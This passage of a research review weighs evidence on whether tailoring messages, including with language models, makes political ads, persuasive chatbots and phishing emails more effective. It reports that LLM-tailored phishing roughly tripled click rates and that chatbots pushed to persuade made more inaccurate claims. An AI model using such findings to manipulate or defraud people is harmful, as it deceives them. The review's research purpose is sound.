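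Field experiments have also tested tailored conversations between people, which should have had a better chance of persuading voters than an ad. Canvassers from an experienced political organisation went to people's doors, asked which issue mattered most to them, and then made the case for a candidate on that issue. With a randomly chosen control group, they talked about something else. In the final two months of the 2016 election, the political conversations changed support for the candidates by about −0.25 points, with a margin of error of 2 points either way. The experiments did not compare tailored with untailored conversations, but they found no overall effect that could be attributed to tailoring.

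Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters in a general election can rely on party labels and have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them. Voters have less information in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in votes on ballot measures. The average effect in ballot-measure campaigns was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). In primaries it was 4.5 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero.

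The effects also depend on timing. Four studies surveyed voters soon after an early contact and again later, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points. Only those in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
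|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads for Rick Perry, candidate for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a 2015 special state election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

This pattern helps reconcile the field experiments with the ad tests by Hewitt and colleagues, in which the average ad did shift vote choice. Those tests ensured that people watched the ads, and survey experiments of this kind usually measure the effect immediately. An ad can therefore shift vote choice in such a test but have no effect left by election day.

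Kalla and Broockman allow for some exceptions late in a general election, and these involve careful targeting. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then wrote to tell them that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. This moved their votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. After an experiment suggested that the flyers won over Black voters and put off white ones, the canvassing group removed many white voters from its lists.

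In both cases the candidate had taken a position that some likely supporters disliked, and the campaign had paid for a survey or an experiment to find those people. Kalla and Broockman warn that these results could be flukes. If they are real, targeting can change votes, but under conditions that most campaigns cannot create, because most voters don't answer surveys and many states don't record voters' race.

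The meta-analysis also provides weak evidence about the kind of advertising at issue here. Most of its experiments tested mail, phone calls or canvassing. Only two of the late general-election estimates concerned online ads, and each had a margin of error of at least 4 points. Nearly all the experiments also tested a single contact, so they could miss an effect that builds up over many contacts, a criticism the pollster Mark Mellman has made of such research.

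### An eight-month digital campaign

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose of advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states during the eight months before the 2020 election. It targeted people whom statistical models placed in the middle of the range of support for Trump, and who seemed neither certain to vote nor certain to stay at home. Before the campaign, it randomly set aside a control group that would see none of its ads. The voters whom Facebook could identify saw an average of 754 ads each.

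The researchers then looked up whether 1,999,282 people in the two groups had voted. The campaign changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points (confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). It appeared to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and to lower it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump.

The evidence for this difference is thin. The gap of 0.7 points only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.036), and it was one of several comparisons between subgroups. The team also decided to use the Trump support score after seeing early voting data, but before seeing final turnout. The gap was larger among early voters, at 1.0 points, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and call it exploratory.

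The larger limitation is that voting records show whether people voted but not which candidate they chose. If Trump supporters stayed home, the ads may have lowered their opinion of Trump or only their enthusiasm, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. It also couldn't detect anyone who switched from Trump to Biden. The experiment rules out large effects of a heavy, targeted digital campaign on turnout, but not on choice of candidate.

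### Removing political ads from people's feeds

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. These were real ads that campaigns had targeted and platforms had delivered, and the control groups saw them as they normally would, without being paid to watch.

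The researchers detected no effect on how favourably people saw the candidates, whether they voted, what they knew about politics, how polarized they were or whether they gave money to campaigns. Unlike Acronym's experiment, this one measured opinions of the candidates directly. It also removed both sides' ads at once, so opposing ads may have cancelled each other out. But campaigns aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, so participants mainly lost ads from the party they already supported, and the researchers found no effect when they analysed Democrats and Republicans separately.

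Small effects remain possible. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, $1,000 of additional ads could have gained a party at most 30 net votes, which might still have made the ads worth buying. The experiment also covered only the last six weeks of a presidential race, when persuasion is hardest according to Kalla and Broockman, and users could still see political ads elsewhere.

Campaigns choose to advertise to their own side partly because they want donations, and fundraising ads were the most common kind in the study. Delivery optimization may also encourage this. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) found that Facebook's delivery skewed who saw political ads. The researchers could test only a small set of ads they bought themselves, but if the pattern is general, campaigns may have to pay extra to reach the other side's voters.

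### How well campaigns know their audience

Matching ads to people pays only if the campaign classifies enough of them correctly, and real campaigns can lose accuracy at several points.

Advertisers first have to find the people they want to target. Acronym had a list of named voters, but Facebook could match only 60 per cent of them to accounts, and Aggarwal and colleagues think some of those matches were wrong. At least 40 per cent of the intended audience therefore never received the targeted ads. The reported effects are averages that include these people, so the effects on those who did receive the ads would have been larger, by a factor of about 1.7 if all the matches were correct.

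The campaign also needs the relevant facts about each person. The voter file showed no party registration for 72 per cent of the people in the experiment, so the researchers used a modelled score of party leaning. The different turnout effects on the two sides, if real, suggest that the score did separate Biden's potential supporters from Trump's. But party leaning is relatively easy to predict. Personality is harder to infer from commercial data, and the ICO's doubts about SCL's models apply most strongly to predictions of personality.

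Inferences about personality can also go out of date. Matz and colleagues give the example of liking *Game of Thrones*, which may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011 but a poor one after it became widely popular. A company that bought a set of personality profiles would have to keep checking them against new questionnaires.

Accurate data about people may not be enough to predict who will change their mind. The canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's study could not predict from ordinary campaign data that its North Carolina flyer would divide voters by race, and found out only by running an experiment. A language model given the same data would have the same difficulty, however well it writes.

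### Finding interested people and changing minds

Targeted ads often get much better responses than untargeted ones, but this can happen without any extra persuasion if they reach people who were already more likely to respond. Suppose an ad for a crossword app causes one extra install per 1,000 people who see it, whoever they are. Among 100,000 people picked at random, 200 would have installed the app anyway, so the total is 300. Among 100,000 crossword fans, 2,000 would have installed it anyway, so the total is 2,100. The targeted campaign has seven times the install rate, but the ad caused 100 installs in each case. Measuring how many installs an ad caused requires a control group that sees no ad, and the trials by Matz and colleagues had none.

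Targeting can also make an ad more effective by showing it to people who would like the product but haven't heard of it. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had originally shown to someone else, so they saw the same number of ads, but the ads suited them less well.

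When an experiment replaced the ads Facebook had targeted at people with other ads from its system, clicks fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Over the longer run, people also spent 13 per cent less active time on Facebook, so they seem to have preferred the ads meant for them. Some of the replacement ads would have suited people by luck, so the experiment probably understates the value of targeting. However, it measures how well Facebook finds people who are already interested in something, such as runners who click on ads for running shoes, rather than whether targeted ads change people's minds.

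The political equivalent is to find supporters and get them to donate or vote. The organisation whose canvassers failed to change votes in the last two months of the 2016 campaign also ran an experiment in North Carolina during that election, in which its visits raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points. A party can gain votes this way without persuading anyone to prefer its candidate, and it may need only a fairly crude prediction of party leaning to identify its supporters.

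## Experiments on single messages tailored by language models

In the simplest experiments on tailoring by language models, each participant reads a fixed text, such as an ad or a political argument, and cannot reply. Some of these experiments found a clear advantage for tailoring, and others found none.

### Ads matched to personality

The results most favourable to tailoring come from seven experiments that researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere ran on 1,788 people, using GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for somebody reserved and quiet. Participants marked on an 11-point scale which ad in each pair they found more effective, and then took a personality test. Extraverts leaned towards the extravert ad, and people high in openness or conscientiousness leaned towards the ads for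 those traits. Matching to agreeableness had no effect. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities didn't noticeably change these preferences.

Later experiments tried other products and causes, with less consistent results. Sneaker ads matched to openness and extraversion did better, but those matched to conscientiousness did not. For three of the five moral values tested, appeals for climate action worked better when they matched the reader's values. Matching had no significant effect for messages encouraging exercise. Overall, 30 of the 33 effects the team tested pointed in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant.

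All seven experiments recorded ratings, and four also asked how much people would be willing to spend or donate, but none took any money or measured any other behaviour. Matching had weaker effects on these amounts than on the ratings. In the experiment that showed each of 320 people only one version of each message, the matched versions got higher ratings but had no significant effect on the amounts people named.

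The first six experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones. The last, with 297 people, compared tailored ads with a generic ad from the same model. The team already knew these people's personalities, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on their most extreme trait. In an analysis of only the first ad each person saw, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a 7-point scale, and people who saw it said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The spending estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from about $5 to $230. For the sneakers, neither difference was significant.

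The researchers suggest that a writer has more to tailor in an ad for a holiday than in one for a pair of shoes. But the generic ads were also a weak comparison. The team asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad" and showed each person one of five such ads at random instead of the best one.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, looked for the same effect in politics. Two of their four studies used real Facebook ads that a language model had scored for appeal to people high or low in openness to experience. In the other two, GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote each ad in two versions, one for each group. About 800 people in each of these two studies rated the persuasiveness of ten ads on a 5-point scale.

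People gave higher ratings to ads that suited their level of openness, but the effects were small. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points for the real ads and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads. The effect for GPT-3's ads was only 0.01 points and not statistically significant, perhaps because its two versions of each ad had nearly the same openness scores.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted people as persuaded if their rating passed 3, the midpoint of the scale. By this measure, a perfectly matched ad would persuade 2,490 more people than an ad with the median level of mismatch.

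That number depends on the cutoff. With the cutoff at the midpoint of 3, someone whose rating rises from 2.98 to 3.02 counts as persuaded. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, close to what a later study of similar ads recorded, raising the average by only about 0.08 points would move an extra 2,490 people past the midpoint. The same rise would move about 1,500 people past 4, the next point up the scale. None of the four studies measured whether the ads changed anyone's political views or vote.

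In the follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested whether a warning could serve as a defence. In three studies, they showed people ads that suited their openness, some with a pop-up warning that the ad seemed to be written to appeal to them. The matched ads scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher than mismatched ones on the 5-point scale, and the warning lowered the matched ads' scores by only 0.02 to 0.08 points.

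Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no practical difference, because the change was well within the 0.126 points they treat as negligible. But the advantage of matching is only slightly above that threshold, and in the third study the warning removed about two fifths of it. The studies show that a warning may not protect people from well-chosen ads, but they used existing Facebook ads and did not test text written by a language model.

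Both teams defend using ratings. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the critics' reply that a correlation across people does not show which message works better. People who already agree with an ad may rate it highly and intend to act on it, even if a lower-rated ad would change more minds.

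### Political arguments that measure attitudes

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared how tailored, generic and mismatched messages affected people's support for a policy position in a single experiment with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote the messages, which were 200-word arguments on four issues. It based the tailored messages on one to nine of the reader's demographic and political attributes, and the mismatched messages on attributes the reader did not have. The table shows how much each kind of message raised average support compared with a control group, in percentage points on the attitude scale.

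| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Across all four issues, the only statistically significant difference was between the generic and mismatched messages, with the tailored messages falling in between. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones.

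The 95 per cent confidence interval for the advantage of tailored over generic messages, calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.226, runs from about −3.6 to +0.9 points. Tailoring might therefore have increased an effect of about 6 points by up to a point, but a gain of several points is very unlikely.

Giving GPT-4 more data about the reader did not help. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but this was the only such difference among the roughly six traits examined, so it may be due to chance.

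Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations:

- The most persuasive case for a policy may depend on the issue and not on the reader, in which case tailoring has nothing to add.
- GPT-4 may have wrong ideas about what particular groups believe, and so tailor its messages badly.
- Training on human feedback may push a model towards the most common view in each group. Messages for Democrats would then address a stereotypical Democrat, which could put off the many who don't fit.

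The first explanation can't account for the results on China and NATO. If the reader's attributes made no difference, tailored messages should have done about as well as generic ones, but on those two issues they did much worse. GPT-4 may have left out its strongest argument to make room for one meant to suit the reader. The other two explanations fit these results better, and both describe weaknesses that a better model might not have.

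Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view using a generic message, a message tailored to the person's demographics and politics, or one of two kinds of short conversation. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

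Argyle and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests a reason. They had another model, GPT-4o, summarize each message's main argument in one sentence, and then compared the summaries. The generic and tailored messages differed in wording, but their main arguments were largely the same. GPT-4 seems to have used one main argument for each side of the issue and presented it differently to different people. Such tailoring can help only if the presentation matters, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's characteristics explicitly.

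These experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of 1 point, which would have added between 25 and 40 per cent to a message's effect. They are strong evidence against the idea that personal data makes political messages several times more persuasive, but weaker evidence against a modest improvement.

### Donations and product ads

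People can agree with an argument without acting on it, so experiments with real money are a useful check. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg had participants read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then gave them a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person.

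Tailored posts raised more than generic ones only in the second of the two studies, which had 642 participants. In that study, the average tailored post received 13.7 per cent of the bonus and the average generic post received 11.1 per cent. The difference was significant and amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

That gain is weak evidence for tailoring by language models because it combines posts by humans and by GPT-4.5. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts. The second study had different readers and different human writers, who were ordinary Americans writing for "someone like you" in the hope of a $10 prize. These writers may have caused much of the improvement, although the study found no significant difference between humans and GPT-4.5 in how much tailoring raised donations.

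Ratings and "likes" for the GPT-4.5 posts alone showed no benefit from tailoring in either study. In the second study, readers gave its generic posts an average of 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. GPT-4.5's posts did do better than the human ones, receiving an average of 13.3 per cent of the bonus against 10.5 per cent.

In a study of commercial advertising, *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 people rate one-line phone ads tailored to readers high in openness or neuroticism. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the ads and humans wrote the rest. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while everyone else gave it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism ad no higher than everyone else did, possibly because anxious people are wary of ads that play on their worries. GPT-3.5's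 tailored ads performed about as well as the human-written ones.

The openness result compares different people's reactions to the same ad, and people who enjoy new things may give higher ratings to any ad for a new phone. The study had no generic ad that could have tested this explanation. It does suggest that a language model could tailor ads more cheaply than a copywriter, but if tailoring by humans adds little, a model that matches them adds little too.

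### Phishing

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, often by posing as someone they trust. Personal details seem to make these emails much more effective. In a trial with about 7,700 recipients at a university, 3.9 per cent of people who received a generic email clicked, compared with 10.0 per cent of those who received one tailored by a language model (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). Generic emails had about the same low click rate whether a human or a model wrote them, so better writing does not explain the difference. Emails tailored by humans had the highest click rate, at 24.2 per cent.

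Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12 per cent of recipients, emails tailored by AI and emails written by human experts each got clicks from 54 per cent, and AI emails that a human had helped with got clicks from 56 per cent.

The jump from 12 to 54 per cent does not measure the effect of tailoring, because the spam was also much less well written. The comparison with the human experts is more useful. They sent their whole group one email suited to students and researchers in general, and the AI's individually tailored emails did no better. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

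Two other studies asked people for their opinions of such emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing detail about their work. The share of responses in which people said they would click rose from 31.9 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 43.0 per cent at the highest. Participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures don't predict how they would respond to real emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people were less suspicious of emails they found more personalized, with a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails.

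Personal details probably matter more in fraud than in argument, because the recipient of a phishing email has to decide whether the sender is genuine, and a correct detail about their job looks like evidence that the sender is. Someone reading an argument about NATO can judge it without knowing who wrote it or why it reached them. Francia and colleagues found that accurate details made emails more believable, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. An email that gets the recipient's job wrong can give the fraud away, whereas a political message based on a wrong guess may only be a little less interesting.

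Attention may also explain some of the difference. Participants in the political experiments had to read the message, while the emails sent by Czybik and colleagues competed with people's other mail.

Phishing meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation more clearly than any of the political messages do, because it works by misrepresenting who is writing and why. So the best evidence that tailoring by a language model adds manipulative power comes from research on fraud. It would be a mistake to apply the near-tripling of clicks to political ads, because their readers usually know that a campaign wants their vote.

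### Old models and newer tests

Most of these experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what tailoring could achieve. Messages from a newer model may reflect more information about what different people believe and rely less on stereotypes.

But a newer model may also write a better generic message, which would make it harder for tailoring to add anything. In a second study by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between human-made phone ads and ads produced with newer models, including GPT-5. They chose the AI ads 59.1 per cent of the time, although those ads were made without any information about the viewer. The AI ads used standard techniques such as expert endorsement and popularity, and one of the researchers picked the most appealing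 versions by hand.

Few recent experiments isolate the effect of tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, compares models at different stages of training. Everyone in the experiment read a tailored text except the control group, which read a neutral one. The paper justifies this by saying that earlier research agrees on the "decisive role" of personalization, and cites an experiment on debates. The experiment can show whether training makes a model more persuasive, but not whether tailoring does.

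*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a more favourable result for replies that challenge abusive posts online. However, replying to a post is different from adapting an ad to a stranger's demographics, because the post shows what the person thinks. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the research as divided, with some studies favouring tailored messages and other large ones finding little benefit over strong generic prompts.

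### Do the comparison and the outcome explain the split?

The table lists the experiments in which a language model wrote the tailored text and the design provides evidence about the effect of tailoring itself. "Generic" means an untailored message written by a language model unless stated otherwise.

| Experiment | Compared with | Outcome | Model | Result for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, first six | Mismatched | Ratings, stated spending | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Mostly better ratings, weaker effects on spending |
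| Columbia, last | Generic | Ratings, stated spending | GPT-3.5 | Better for a holiday, no clear gain for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Mismatched | Ratings | GPT-3, ChatGPT | Small gain with ChatGPT only |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first study | Same ad, other readers | Ratings | GPT-3.5 | Better for one trait of two |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Mismatched | Attitudes | GPT-4 | 1.7 points better, not significant |
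| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic | Attitudes | GPT-4 | 1.4 points worse, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic | Attitudes | GPT-4 | No clear gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Mismatched | Ratings | GPT-4.5 | Better in both studies |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic | Ratings | GPT-4.5 | No gain in either study |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic, human and AI | Donations | GPT-4.5 and humans | Better in one study of two |
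| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | Clicks on phishing emails | Several open models | 10.0 against 3.9 per cent |

The results depend a good deal on which message the tailored one is compared with. Two of the experiments compared tailored messages with both mismatched and generic ones on the same outcome. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailoring had an apparent advantage of 1.7 points over mismatched messages but a disadvantage of 1.4 points against generic ones. In Caffier and colleagues' experiment, tailored messages had a clear advantage in ratings over mismatched messages but not over generic ones. Most of the favourable results in the table come from comparisons with mismatched messages.

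The effect of the outcome measure is harder to isolate. The Columbia team found stronger effects on ratings than on stated spending in the same experiments, which fits the idea that people notice and like a message that suits them without acting on it. But tailoring didn't improve even the ratings of the GPT-4.5 donation posts when they were compared with generic posts. The political studies can't separate the effect of the outcome measure from that of the comparison message, because the one that used ratings compared matched with mismatched ads, while the evidence against tailoring comes from comparing attitudes after tailored and generic messages.

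Neither explanation accounts for the holiday ad or the phishing trial, where tailored messages beat generic ones that a language model had also written. The generic holiday ad came from a very basic prompt, whereas Argyle and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for the most persuasive generic message it could write. A stronger generic ad for Rome might have matched the tailored ones. But people also want different things from a holiday, and a model told whether someone prefers nightlife or quiet churches can offer them a different trip. The reader's age and party were much less useful to GPT-4 for tailoring a message about sanctions against China.

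## Experiments on tailored conversations

A chatbot can tailor what it says using a stored profile, such as a person's age and party, and by answering what the person has just said. Advertisers already have profiles, but an ad can't respond to a viewer who wonders what a policy will cost. Tailoring through conversation is therefore new to advertising, though political canvassers have always answered objections on the doorstep.

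Most experiments on tailored conversations vary only the profile, so they can't show what answering people is worth.

### Debates against GPT-4

In the widely cited *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers then assigned each person a random side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. The debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants then rated their agreement again.

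In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was told to use these facts to choose arguments more likely to persuade that person. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

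| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Raising even odds by 81.2 per cent gives odds of 1.81 to 1, so Salvi and colleagues also describe GPT-4 with personal data as the more persuasive opponent 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. In a simpler analysis, the effect is 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

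The 81 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it can't show how much the data contributed. Some of the effect may come from GPT-4 arguing better than people do. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the figure as evidence that a chatbot can individualize its influence during an exchange, but GPT-4 had the profile before the debate began.

The effect of the profile is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but the *Author Correction* (2026) fixes a calculation error and gives *p* = 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment cannot rule out that the profile slightly lowers the odds or that it more than doubles them.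 The result therefore does not establish that tailoring helps, and it is at most weak evidence against a benefit.

The format also makes the result hard to apply to advertising. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they were arguing for. People who spend ten minutes defending a position may persuade themselves of it, whereas people who see an ad aren't asked to argue.

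It is unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Its writing style was much the same with and without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues when it had them. Argyle and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4's main arguments hardly changed when it tailored them.

### What a profile adds to a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments large enough to measure a much smaller effect. In total, 76,977 adults in the UK took part, and the researchers used 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

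- They gave the model the participant's starting attitude and the reason the participant had typed for holding it.
- They trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This included the attitude, the typed reason and nine other facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using the same personal data. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction.

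On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5 per cent. The 11 separate estimates for different models and methods ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Some are imprecise, with intervals that reach about 2 points, so a particular combination of model and method could work better than the average suggests.

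This test favored tailoring because the chatbot had each person's own explanation of what they think, which advertisers rarely have. But the conversation format made a benefit harder to find, because a chatbot without the data can learn much of the same information from the person's first reply, so the data may only save it a turn. A profile could help more in an ad, which gets no replies, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from profiles in fixed messages either.

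Several other changes had larger effects in the same experiments. The table shows each gain as a percentage of the effect without that change.

| Change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 5% |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 | 6% |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 | 32% |
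| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 41% |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 52% |

The published figure is 41 per cent, but dividing 2.94 points by the fixed text's reported effect of 6.1 points gives 48 per cent. On either figure, moving from a fixed text to a conversation added about seven times as much as personal data did. Training for persuasion had a smaller effect in commercial models, where it added little more than a profile did.

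In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland who talked with an AI that argued for a candidate. According to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, these conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video ads typically do. This advantage applies to people willing to have the conversation. It can't be credited to tailoring, because a conversation also differs from a video in length, content and the effort it takes.

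### Information density

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggest that a chatbot persuades largely by supplying information. The researchers measured "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "The policy costs £2 billion a year" would count, but "the policy is unfair" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

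The table shows the effects of the eight randomly assigned instructions in the last of the three experiments, in points relative to the basic instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to basic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
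| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Chatbots that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Across all three experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. However, chatbots that stressed other people's agreement made 12 claims and were less persuasive than chatbots with the basic instruction, which made about four. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change other things, such as how long or how confident the replies are.

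The instructions in the last two rows told the model to adapt to the person. One asked it to fit its case to the person's values, and the other to listen at length before making any case. Both did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. This suggests that adapting has a drawback. A conversation lasted about seven turns, and a model that uses several of them to ask questions has fewer left for evidence. The results don't show that answering people is useless, since the chatbots did so under all eight instructions.

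Telling the models to supply facts and evidence also made them less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points. In those conditions, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the experiments overall.

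The false claims seem to be a by-product of this approach, not the reason it works. In one test, a model told to invent information made more false claims than a model told to present real evidence, but was no more persuasive.

### Slowing the AI down

If chatbots persuade by how much they say, they should lose their advantage over people when they have to write as slowly and briefly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this as part of four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. All the AI models had instructions to rely on information.

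The AI beat every group of humans. It led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It led the strongest opponents, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and matched it against debaters who had since practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI tied with them (difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

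The restriction cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7.

Both the restricted AI and the debaters could respond to what people said, and they were equally persuasive. So the AI had no detectable advantage in choosing what to say to a particular person when its replies were limited to human length. However, the experiment changed speed and length together, and a 55-word reply has less room to address someone's objection. People felt less understood when the AI was restricted, so the restriction may have made it less responsive as well as less informative.

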